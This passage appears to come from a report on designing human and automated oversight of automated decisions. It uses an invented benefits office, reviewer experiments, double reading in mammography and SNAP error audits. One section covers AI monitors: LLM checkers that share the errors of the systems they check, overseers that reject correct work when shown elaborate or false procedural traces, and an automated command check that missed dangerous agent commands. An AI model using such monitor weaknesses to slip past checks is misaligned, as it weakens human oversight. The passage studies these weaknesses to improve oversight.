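The effect doesn't depend on an especially persuasive text. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a set amount. Everyone saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw explanations followed the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong.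 This happened even though participants learned after every case whether they had been right, which office reviewers rarely do.

Explanations can also make reviewers more likely to override an AI without making their overrides more accurate. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI used biographies to predict whether people were teachers or professors. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override it when the explanation highlighted words related to gender, such as "he" or "she", instead of words related to the job. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

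An office can't drop the reasons, because refused claimants need them and a reviewer has to be able to check them. It can show them after the reviewer has answered, and make them specific. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites research in which people judged a language model's answers better when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. A reason such as "The claimant's circumstances do not meet the income criteria" gives the reviewer nothing to look up. Replacing it with "Income of £1,400, payroll record for February" gives the reviewer a document and a date to compare with the claim.

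### Telling the reviewer which advice to doubt

In the nudge trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations.

The nudge was meant to help physicians judge when to be suspicious of a recommendation. Physicians in the treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as a general guide to how much to trust it. For each case, they also saw a numerical accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. The control group saw only the recommendations.

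Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points on each of those. In the earlier trial with doctors in Pakistan, flawed advice lowered scores by 11.6 points before adjustment. The nudge may therefore recover much of that loss, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

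The physicians received both cues together, so the trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The light also depends on the other models detecting the error. They may detect errors that researchers planted in ChatGPT's advice more easily than errors a system makes by itself, some of which they might make too. If they miss an error, the reviewer would see a green light beside a wrong decision and might check it less carefully than if there had been no light.

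A benefits office could give reviewers two cues. It could tell them how often flagged cases turn out to be wrong, and it could mark the particular fact in doubt, such as "payroll record is older than the claim". A reviewer can check a warning like that, whereas an amber light is only a general warning to be careful.

### Asking for reasons whichever way the reviewer decides

Requiring reviewers to explain only their overrides makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, though many offices would think the rule sensible because an override changes something. Suppose a reviewer has three minutes a case, can agree with one click, and needs five minutes to write up an override. Each override puts the reviewer nearly two cases behind. A reviewer who thinks a refusal has a one-in-three chance of being wrong has a good reason to let it stand, particularly if a manager reads the explanations for overrides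 and never looks at the agreements.

Extra approvals have the same effect. In Allegheny County, for example, child protection workers needed a supervisor's permission to skip investigating a family with a top risk score.

Requiring a reason for both answers removes the imbalance, but it takes time. If writing one adds two minutes to a 15-minute reading, 500 hours will cover about 1,760 refusals instead of 2,000, containing about 70 wrong decisions instead of 80. If reviewers caught 40% of the wrong decisions before, they would have to catch about 45% for the office to correct as many errors. The experiments above varied what people saw and when they answered, but did not test whether written reasons produce a gain of that size.

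The gain will be small if reviewers paste "income over limit, agree" into every file. As Bainbridge observed of control-room logs, people can write things down without taking them in. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* describes a related problem, in which a text has the form of an explanation but serves only to win approval. It proposes that whoever makes an important choice should record what would have led them to choose differently. In the example above, a reviewer might write: "Can't tell. Last pay is February. Grant if the employer confirms that the job ended on 2 March." A reviewer could invent such a condition, but a colleague can check it against the file, which isn't possible with "agree".

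Reviewers also need to give reasons of this kind when they override a decision. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges used their discretion in racially patterned ways when working with the same risk score. The rules didn't require the judges to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, so the pattern became visible only in a later statistical study.

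The simplest way to make agreeing and disagreeing with the machine take equal effort is to have reviewers write their reason before they see its decision. They don't yet know which they are doing, so neither answer takes more work. If they later change their minds, the office should ask for only one more line explaining why, whether they moved towards the machine's answer or away from it.

### Work that people can keep doing

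All of this takes more effort from reviewers, who have to keep it up for months. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with small groups of psychologists and computer scientists. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of two exam exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer.

Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and check those areas, or to focus on borderline cases, where a single point could change the result. Some focused on the tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which may keep up morale but is a poor way to find errors. Participants also wanted a clear description of their role, some insight into how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with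 other reviewers.

A benefits reviewer could use the borderline approach within a file by looking hardest at any figure close to a legal limit. The reviewer would still need to read the rest of the file if the office wants to count the review as meaningful human involvement.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) then followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor reviewed at least five of its conversations a week from anonymised records. The tutors could see a whole exchange, but only after it had finished, so, like the benefits reviewers, they could not step in and ask a question.

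The tutors had enough freedom and a tolerable workload, but they found the task repetitive, felt cut off from the students and each other, and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. In the last weeks, the researchers changed the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to focus on made the work more stimulating, and they valued a feature for sharing cases with colleagues. The study had only eight tutors and no comparison group, so it's unclear how much these changes would help elsewhere. The researchers also focused on how the tutors experienced the work, not on how many faults they found. If an office copies the sharing feature, reviewers should record their own answers first so that one person's mistake doesn't spread.

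With the new interface, the tutors still doubted whether their work mattered. They had reason to, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before letting it affect students, and the team used their feedback to update the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that this is a fault in how the oversight is organised, which a better interface can't fix. The benefits office could avoid it by telling reviewers what happened after they changed or questioned a decision, such as whether the employer confirmed the leaving date and whether the claimant was paid.

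## Adding a second reviewer

When one reviewer misses 40% of the wrong decisions, a second will find most of those only if the two overlook different errors and both work as hard as they would alone. The office also has to decide what to do when the reviewers disagree.

### Four arrangements

In *blind parallel review*, two people read the same case and neither sees the other's answer. An office could instead show the second person the first verdict, which is quicker but makes it easier to agree. To save time, the second person could read only the cases where the first reviewer would change the machine's decision. Two blind reviewers can also send the cases they disagree on to a tie-breaker.

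Suppose the benefits office tries these on 1,000 refusals, of which 40 are wrong. Each reviewer misses 40% of the wrong refusals and would wrongly change 5% of the correct ones. Each reading takes 15 minutes. We assume for now that the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

| Arrangement | Hours | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals wrongly changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 250 | 24 | 48 |
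| Second person reads only the disagreements, and both must agree to a change | 268 | 14 | 2 |
| Two blind reviewers, and either can change the decision | 500 | 34 | 94 |
| Two blind reviewers, with a tie-breaker reading the same file | 528 | 26 | 7 |

Letting either reviewer change the decision corrects the most errors but also overturns the most correct refusals. Having the second reviewer check only the cases where the first disagreed with the automated decision takes 18 extra hours and prevents nearly all the wrong changes. But the second reviewer then never sees the 16 errors that the first accepted, and blocks 10 of the first reviewer's 24 good corrections.

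The office corrects only two more errors than a single reviewer would, despite 278 extra hours of work, because a tie-breaker with the same file and the same skill also misses 40% of the errors. If the tie-breaker could telephone the claimant or the employer and settle every dispute correctly, the office would correct 34 errors and wrongly change only 2 decisions. Giving the tie-breaker new evidence therefore seems more useful than choosing someone senior.

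The table leaves out the case where the second reviewer can see the first verdict, because the result depends on how much the second reviewer defers to it. A second reviewer who always deferred would add 250 hours of work and correct no errors.

In May 2026, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* recommended that more than one person independently oversee any decision with legal effects. This is broader than the two-person rule in the EU AI Act, which covers only biometric matches. The checklist also recommends documenting how ties are broken and recording how often overseers agree. Every benefit decision has legal effects, so following the recommendation would mean reading all of them twice. That would take the office 5,000 hours a month, ten times the hours it has available. The EDPS offers the checklist to EU institutions for self-assessment, not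 as a test of legal compliance.

### When both reviewers miss the same errors

Two reviewers with the same file and the same training will probably overlook some of the same errors. Let *m* be the share of errors that each reviewer misses, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their misses. If ρ is 0, one reviewer's miss tells us nothing about whether the other will miss the same error. If ρ is 1, they miss exactly the same ones. The share of errors that both miss is

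*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

The first term is the share they would both miss by coincidence, and the second is the addition from shared blind spots. With *m* at 40%, the results for the office's 40 wrong refusals are:

| ρ | Errors both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second finds | Errors found between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 60% | 34 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 30% | 29 |
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 24 |

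In Robodebt, ρ would have been close to 1 for anyone working from the yearly total. The office could try to lower ρ by giving the second reviewer information the first didn't have, such as a fresh payroll query.

A second reading also competes with a first reading of some other case. In 500 hours, the office could read 1,000 refusals twice and find at most 34 errors, or read 2,000 refusals once and find 48. In general, if all errors do equal harm, a second reading finds more errors than a first reading elsewhere only when the case is more than

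1 ÷ [*m*(1 − ρ)]

times as likely to be wrong as the unread one. With *m* at 40%, that is 2.5 times when ρ is 0 and 5 times when ρ is 0.5. The office's refusals are 3.5 times as likely to be wrong as its approvals, so rereading a refusal is better than opening an unread approval only if ρ is below about 0.3.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Blind parallel review also lets an office estimate how many errors both reviewers missed, by a method that ecologists use to count animals when they can't catch them all.

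Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 wrong refusals and the second finds 24, with 18 in common. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If the second reviewer also finds 60% of all the errors, then 24 is 60% of the total, and the total is about 40:

30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40.

Together they found 36 different errors, so about 4 remain. This estimate only works if somebody confirms that the 36 are errors, and if neither reviewer saw the other's answers. Otherwise the second reviewer would repeat many of the first one's answers, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

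Correlated misses have the same effect. Suppose the 1,000 files also contained 20 errors that nobody could detect without calling the claimant. Neither reviewer would find any of these, so the counts would still be 30, 24 and 18, and the estimate would still be 40 when the true total was 60. If the reviewers specialised, for example if one mostly checked income and the other housing costs, they would tend to find few of the same errors, and the estimate would be too high. Chance also matters with numbers this small, since an overlap of 15 instead of 18 would raise the estimate to 48.

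### How hard people work when someone else is checking

The arithmetic so far treats *m* as fixed, but a reviewer may miss more after learning that a colleague is checking the same cases. Psychologists use the term *social loafing* for people putting less effort into a shared task than they would alone.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) had people do several tasks at once, one of which was to cross-check an automated system. Some worked alone and others shared the checking with a partner. Those who shared it and expected only the team's result to count made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than those working alone, and each pair together did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they each checked about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

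In the benefits office, a 25% drop would reduce each reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 45%. Two such reviewers would together catch about 70% if their misses were independent. With ρ at 0.5, they would catch 57%, less than the 60% that a single reviewer with full responsibility would catch.

People's attention may drop even when they spend just as long on a case. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students inspected images of circuit boards for defects. Half received boards that a robot had supposedly checked and marked first. The robot was reliable until the last quarter of the task, when it missed five defects. People working after it found 3.3 of the five on average, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups examined almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time and said they had tried hard. A second reviewer in the benefits office might also open every document but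 take in less of each one.

Later experiments suggest that the loss depends on how the reviews are arranged. In Cymek's *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024), participants searched blurred images resembling mammograms for a letter E among Fs. In the first experiment, people who believed they had a partner but could not see the partner's marks worked as hard as people working alone. People working alone found about 40% of the targets, so two working independently should together find about 64%, and the teams found 71%.

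In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a reliable colleague. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for the first inspectors, who knew that somebody would see their work. In the final quarter, the supposed colleague stopped marking targets. The second inspectors then found an average of 3.1 of the nine targets, about the same as the 3.2 found by people working alone. Teams found 67% of the targets in that quarter, close to the 70% that blind teams found in the same quarter of the first experiment.

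That is milder than the 2018 result. Cymek suggests that workload may explain the difference, because people had no competing tasks. An earlier experiment with competing tasks found a large drop in effort among people who could see a reliable colleague's verdict, but none when people worked blind. Each group in the 2024 experiments had only about 20 people, so a moderate drop could have gone undetected. Blind review with individual feedback seems safer for a busy office.

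Many hospitals use a second reviewer for medicines, requiring two nurses to check each one before giving it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The nurses nearly always carried out the required double checks, but rarely independently. Most checks were "primed", meaning the second nurse already had the first one's answer. According to IVTeam's *Double checking and medication administration errors*, which reproduces the study's conclusions, primed checks reduced neither the number nor the severity of errors compared with a check by one nurse. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

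According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study, errors were fewer and less serious when nurses double-checked without being required to. Perhaps these nurses asked for help because something about the dose worried them. They may also have been more careful, or had more time. The study was observational, so the researchers can't separate these explanations.

According to Patient Safety Learning, the 2019 systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found too little evidence to say that two checks prevent more errors than one. Most of the studies it covered had not established whether the checks were independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that hospital records can show that two nurses completed a check, but not that each of them thought about it. It lists interruptions, high workloads and the lack of a second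 nurse among the reasons checks don't happen as intended. An office that required two signatures on each refusal could easily have the same problems.

### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast screening provides better evidence on second reviewers because many European programmes have two people read every mammogram and can later identify many of the cancers both missed.

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screenings in the Netherlands. Two radiologists read each one without knowing the other's result, and the programme recalled a woman for tests if either suspected cancer. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers found another 82, an increase of 13%, but they also recalled 530 more women who turned out not to have cancer, or more than six for each extra cancer found. Most of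 the extra cancers were small or early-stage, and some might never have caused harm.

Another 162 cancers were diagnosed between screenings. The second readers therefore found only about a third of the cancers that the first readers had missed, although the first readers had found more than 70% of the total. If both readers missed cancers equally often, ρ is about 0.5. Some of the 162 cancers were probably not visible at screening, and ρ would be lower without them. This makes little difference to the programme, because another look at the same image could not have found those cancers.

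Breast screening in England gives some idea of how seeing the first reader's verdict affects the second reader. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blind second readings with open ones, in which the first verdict was visible, for 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second reader disagreed in 38.6% of blind readings and 33.0% of open ones. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, seeing the verdict made almost no difference.

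All the centres in that study sent disagreements to a third reader or a group, so when a second reader went along with a recall, the woman's case usually missed that extra review. The recall rate was slightly lower with blind reading (3.96%) than without it (4.16%), and cancer detection was about the same. Differences between centres may explain part of the lower recall rate, since first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind. Cooper and colleagues cite a comparison from a Dutch programme that did not arbitrate disagreements. Blind double reading found 83% of cancers there, compared with 76% for open double reading, but it also came with more biopsies of healthy tissue.

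The identity of the first reader can matter too. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, examined 83,265 sets of mammograms from a Scottish service where the second reader could look up the first reader's name and opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues who had more experience than they did. This had no measurable effect on the number of cancers found, though a study of only 11 readers could have missed an effect. The benefits office could avoid the risk by hiding the first reviewer's name along with the verdict.

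*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported screening. In the second group, AI was used to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each examination and to help them spot suspicious areas.

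| | Double reading without AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The AI-supported group did at least as well on every measure with less reading. The difference in cancers between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI support was not appreciably worse. Because the AI both chose the number of readers and marked the images, we can't tell how much each function contributed. The trial shows that a programme can drop the second human reading for many cases without finding fewer cancers, if it has a good way to choose them. That fits the arithmetic above, in which a second reading is worthwhile mainly for cases with an unusually high chance of error.

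### Language models as second reviewers

A language model can read every file in the benefits office for very little money, and its checks won't become less thorough when someone else is also reviewing the files. But it may make the same mistakes as the system it checks.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company tended to share more errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so using the two best models doesn't ensure independent opinions. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong,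 although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marking model overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted shared mistakes as correct. In an office, a model checking decisions this way would approve the wrong refusals that it would have issued itself.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because nobody knows in advance which model will be best and the vote included weaker ones. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the majority outvoted a correct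 model on about 14% of questions. When models disagree, an office would do better to show the case to a person than to accept the majority answer.

None of these figures is a value of ρ for benefit decisions. A refusal is either right or wrong, so two models that both get it wrong always agree, and the office needs to know how often they go wrong on the same claims. It can measure this by running a candidate checker on old refusals it knows were wrong. The share the checker catches is a better guide than its overall accuracy.

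The checker can also reject too much. In September 2026, Chen, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers* on five models that checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Half the recommendations were correct and half broke one requirement, and the customer reviews supplied to the checker always contained evidence of the fault. The researchers varied the *procedural trace*, an account of the steps the recommending model had supposedly taken. Some checkers saw no trace, while others saw a short summary or a detailed walk through each requirement. The most elaborate version also claimed that a particular requirement had been rechecked, and this claim was false when the recommendation broke that requirement.

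The models rejected at least 99% of the faulty recommendations whichever version of the trace they saw, so confident traces rarely fooled them. But longer traces made some of them reject correct recommendations. When the reviews didn't identify the restaurant they described, the five models together wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations without a trace and 60% with a detailed one. Qwen3-Next-80B did worst, going from 58% without a trace to 96% with the most elaborate one. Two Claude Opus models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

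About 60% of the wrong rejections included a complaint that the checker couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated that complaint and, with the most elaborate trace, reduced Qwen's rate of wrong rejections from 96% to 65%. Three of the models still rejected more correct work as the trace grew longer, sometimes because no review confirmed that a requirement was met. Qwen's stated confidence didn't help identify these mistakes, because it averaged about 94 out of 100 for wrong rejections and 95 for correct acceptances.

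False rejections would take up a lot of staff time in the benefits office, where 960 of every 1,000 refusals are correct. If the checker wrongly rejected 39% of those, it would send 374 to a person, who would need 94 hours to read them. At 60%, it would send 576, which would take 144 hours. Restaurant recommendations are very different from benefit claims, and newer models may do better, but an office should measure false rejections before it lets a model send cases to its staff. It should also label each document with the person and period it concerns, and withhold from the checker the first system's account of how carefully it worked. The near-perfect detection rate is less informative, because the checker always had the evidence of each fault in front of it, while in the benefits office some of that evidence is missing from the file.

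### Adding a person to an automated check

In its test of dangerous commands, Anthropic measured human approval and an automated check on the same 1,053 commands. The results show that a second reviewer can add little when the first is much better.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
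| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The automated check caught 937 commands by itself, or 89.0%. Adding the testers' refusals raises the total to 943, or 89.6%. To catch those six extra commands, people would have had to answer every approval request, including the routine ones. Adding the automated check to human approval, by contrast, catches 800 more commands, so the benefit of a second reviewer depends heavily on which one is already in place.

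Testers refused about 5% of the commands that the automated check let through, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. The 5% is imprecise because it rests on six cases, but it suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to notice. The combined figure is also a calculation, since the testers did not know about an automated check, and knowing about one might have made them less careful. It covers only dangerous commands, so it does not measure how many safe ones the check and a tester together would have blocked.

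In its automatic mode, Claude Code now involves the user mainly when the check blocks something. The agent then looks for a safer method or asks the user for permission, and it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users avoid most permission requests and can correct false alarms, but they cannot catch commands that the check wrongly allows. Reviewing only disagreements has the same limitation.

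Anthropic planted every dangerous command, so its figures can also be used to test the overlap estimate. The estimate is 143 × 937 ÷ 137, or about 978 commands, which would mean that 35 got past both the tester and the automated check, but 110 actually did. The estimate left out two-thirds of the commands that neither had caught, even though the correlation between the tester's misses and the automated check's was only about 0.09.

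## Auditing a sample of finished decisions

If the office audits a random sample of finished decisions, the share found wrong estimates the share wrong in the whole caseload. Unlike the overlap estimate, this estimate doesn't depend on which errors reviewers flagged. A real benefits office could use it to get the error figures that are given for the invented one. An audit can't replace case review where the law requires meaningful human involvement in each decision.

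### The procedure

1. Define what counts as an error.
2. Draw cases at random within groups, such as refusals and approvals.
3. Decide each case again blind.
4. Compare the new decisions with the old ones and settle the differences.
5. Estimate the error rate in each group and overall.
6. Correct the wrong decisions.
7. Look for causes that several errors share.

A refusal can contradict the evidence in the file, or it can fit that evidence and still be wrong on the facts, for example if nobody knew that the claimant had lost a job. The benefits office counts both kinds as wrong, but its auditors should record which kind they found, because better reviewers might catch the first kind, while only new evidence would reveal the second.

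To draw the sample, the office can list the month's refusals, pick a random starting point and take every *k*th case. For a sample of 300 from 3,000 refusals, *k* is 10, so a random start of 7 gives the 7th, 17th and 27th refusals, and so on. The list has to be complete, and auditors must not swap a difficult case for an easier one. If they replaced every file that had papers missing, they would probably leave out many of the errors. *§ 275.11 Sampling*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations' rules for auditing food assistance, recommends this method and forbids substitutions.

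For the blind decisions in the third step, the office can shuffle equal numbers of refusals and approvals together, so the auditor can't guess which is which. "Grant" and "refuse" are then both common answers, which may also reduce the tendency to overlook rare errors.

The auditors also need a way to get new evidence, such as calling the claimant or the employer.

### How many cases to check

If a share *p* of decisions is wrong and the office checks *n* of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly

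*d* = 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*], which gives *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*².

To estimate an error rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, the office needs 3.84 × 0.0196 ÷ 0.0001, or about 750 cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many, or about 3,000. The office has to guess the error rate beforehand, but it can use the result of its last audit.

The total number of decisions doesn't appear in the formula, and it makes little difference unless the sample is a large part of the total. A fixed percentage is therefore a poor way to set the sample size. The EDPS checklist gives "10% of the total" as an example of a sampling rate. An office that makes 200 decisions a month would check 20. With an error rate of 2%, the chance that those 20 include any error at all is

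1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%.

If a small office audited 10% of its decisions each month, the auditors would find nothing wrong in two months out of three. In an office with 10,000 decisions, a 10% sample would be 1,000 cases, more than it needs for a margin of error of one percentage point. The small office would do better to combine several months' samples or check every case for a while.

A sample with no errors can still come from a system that makes some. If the error rate is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* correct cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 300 cases with no errors, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. After 20, the limit is only about 14% (3/*n* is a little too high for small samples). Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one decision in 1,000 is wrong would take about 3,000 cases with no errors.

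### Checking 300 refusals and 300 approvals

Suppose the benefits office audits 300 of each, and its auditors make no mistakes. A typical result would be:

| | Refusals | Approvals | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a month | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Checked | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Found wrong | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Estimated share wrong | 4.0% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Estimated number wrong | 120 | 70 | 190 |

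The overall rate is not 15 ÷ 600, or 2.5%, because refusals make up half the sample but only 30% of the caseload. The office has to weight each group by its real share:

0.3 × 4.0% + 0.7 × 1.0% = 1.9%.

The margin of error combines the two groups in a similar way:

1.96 × √[0.3² × 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 300 + 0.7² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 300] = 1.0 percentage point.

The office can therefore say that between about 90 and 290 of the month's decisions were wrong. For refusals alone, the error rate is between 1.8% and 6.2%. With only three errors among the approvals, the simple formula gives a lower limit below zero. The office should use an exact calculation there, which gives a range of about 0.2% to 2.9%.

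At 15 minutes a case, this takes 150 hours. The office could instead check 100 of each every month, which takes 50 hours a month and gives about the same precision over a quarter.

Samples of this size are too small to show modest changes. If the auditors found 12 wrong refusals in a sample of 300 one month, they would have to find about 24 in a later month's sample before the office could be reasonably sure that the system had got worse.

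### When the auditor is wrong

Auditors make mistakes too. If *c* is the share of wrong decisions that they recognise as wrong, and *f* is the share of correct decisions that they mistakenly call wrong, then

share called wrong = *c* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose the auditors are no better than the reviewers in the last section, so that *c* is 60% and *f* is 5%. Among 300 refusals with 12 errors, they would find about 7 of the errors and also object to about 14 correct decisions. Counting all 21 as errors would give an error rate of 7%, when the true rate is 4%.

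Most offices would recheck those 21 cases before telling anyone that the system had failed. If the recheck is accurate, it removes the 14 false alarms. But nobody rechecks the 279 cases where the auditor agreed with the system, so the 5 missed errors stay hidden. The estimate falls to 7 in 300, or 2.3%, and the office reports 70 wrong refusals a month when there are 120.

After removing the false alarms, the office can largely correct the estimate by dividing it by the catch rate. With an estimate of 2.3% and a catch rate of 0.6, the corrected figure is about 3.8%. To estimate the catch rate, the office can plant errors in the audit or have a second auditor decide a random selection of the cases, including ones where the first auditor agreed with the machine. Neither method accounts for errors that no auditor has the evidence to see.

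### How the United States audits food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the US buy food. More than 37 million people received it in March 2026, according to ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026). States decide who qualifies and how much they get, and the federal government pays for the benefits. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) audits the states' decisions under rules that go back more than 40 years.

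Every month, each state draws one sample of households that receive benefits and another of cases in which it denied, suspended or ended them. A state with at least 60,000 recipient households must sample at least 2,400 of them a year, or 1,020 if it promises not to blame the sample size for its error rate. The minimum doesn't rise for larger states. In the 2023 fiscal year, states reviewed 45,467 of 22.2 million households, or about 0.2%, according to *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026).

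According to APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026), state reviewers, besides rereading the file, interview the household, contact other people who know its circumstances and verify the facts independently. APHSA, which represents state agencies, points out that caseworkers have far less time and must decide with whatever information is available. A review may therefore find an error in a decision that looked correct when the caseworker made it.

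USDA has estimated that one review takes about nine hours, and Bauer and Schanzenbach put the total cost at about $100 million a year. At nine hours each, the benefits office's 600 cases would take 5,400 hours, or nearly 11 months of all its reviewers' time. An audit at 15 minutes a case takes much less time, but it will miss errors that only interviews and outside records reveal.

Federal staff then re-review some of the cases, with a target of 400 for large states. USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* explains that the department combines the state and federal findings by regression, a statistical method for estimating one quantity from another. As a simplified example, suppose a state finds an error rate of 8% in its whole sample and 7% in the cases that federal staff recheck. If federal staff find 9% in those same cases, the state's reviews are understating the rate by about two points, so the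 corrected figure is about 10%. This method addresses the problem of auditors missing errors, because federal staff also recheck cases that the state called correct.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 275.3 Federal monitoring*, federal reviewers work from the household's file and the state reviewer's own records, so their recheck isn't blind. They can telephone the household or investigate further but aren't required to. If the state disputes a finding, it has 20 days to ask for a decision from an arbitrator who took no direct part in the recheck.

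The result is the *payment error rate*, the total of overpayments and underpayments divided by all benefits paid. If one household gets $100 too much and another gets $100 too little, the error is $200. In the 2026 fiscal year, reviewers ignore differences of up to $58. Because the rate measures dollars rather than decisions, we can't compare it directly with the 2% in the benefits office.

For the 2025 fiscal year, USDA (2026) reported a national rate of 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in incorrect payments. The total includes money that states should have paid and didn't, though USDA described it as "significant waste". The total also doesn't measure fraud, and APHSA says most of the errors are unintentional.

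Wrongful denials don't count towards the payment error rate. States do sample denied cases, but federal reviewers mainly check whether the file in those cases justifies the state's finding. A state could therefore lower its payment error rate by turning away people whose income is hard to verify, even if many of them were eligible. The benefits office would also miss wrongful denials if it audited only its approvals.

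### What the states stand to pay

From October 2027, a state with an error rate of at least 6% must pay 5% of the cost of its SNAP benefits. The share rises to 10% if the error rate is at least 8%, and to 15% if it is at least 10%. Missouri's rate was 8.7% in 2025. If it does no better in 2026, it could owe about $150 million a year, according to ABC News.

The samples are too small for such narrow bands. The average standard error of a state's rate is about 1.1 percentage points, so a typical 95% confidence interval is 4.4 points wide, while the middle bands are two points wide. Illinois had a rate of 9.91% in 2023. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that, with no change in the state's administration, a new sample of the same size would have had a 51% chance of putting Illinois in the 10% band and a 46% chance of putting it in the 15% band.

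Another rule gives states with an error rate of about 13.3% or more a temporary delay before they have to pay, so a state at 13% could save money for a while by making slightly more mistakes.

Bauer and Schanzenbach want Congress to repeal the cost sharing. Their statistics support the narrower conclusion that the rate is too imprecise to sort states into two-point bands. It can still identify extreme cases, since chance can't explain the gap between South Dakota at about 2.5% and Alaska at over 23%. By the formula above, reducing a typical state's margin to one point would take four to five times as many reviews.

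USDA's older penalties allow for this uncertainty. A state is liable only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its error rate is above 105% of the national rate for two years in a row. An office could use the same approach to hold a manager or a supplier responsible for an error rate.

The timetable may change. On 6 December 2026, leaders of the congressional agriculture committees proposed postponing the cost sharing until the 2030 fiscal year (Higham, 2026, *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*). Congress has not yet passed the farm bill.

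### States that biased their own reviews

Long before the new law, USDA paid bonuses to the states that reported the lowest or most improved error rates. Several states hired a consultant, Julie Osnes, to help them reduce their rates.

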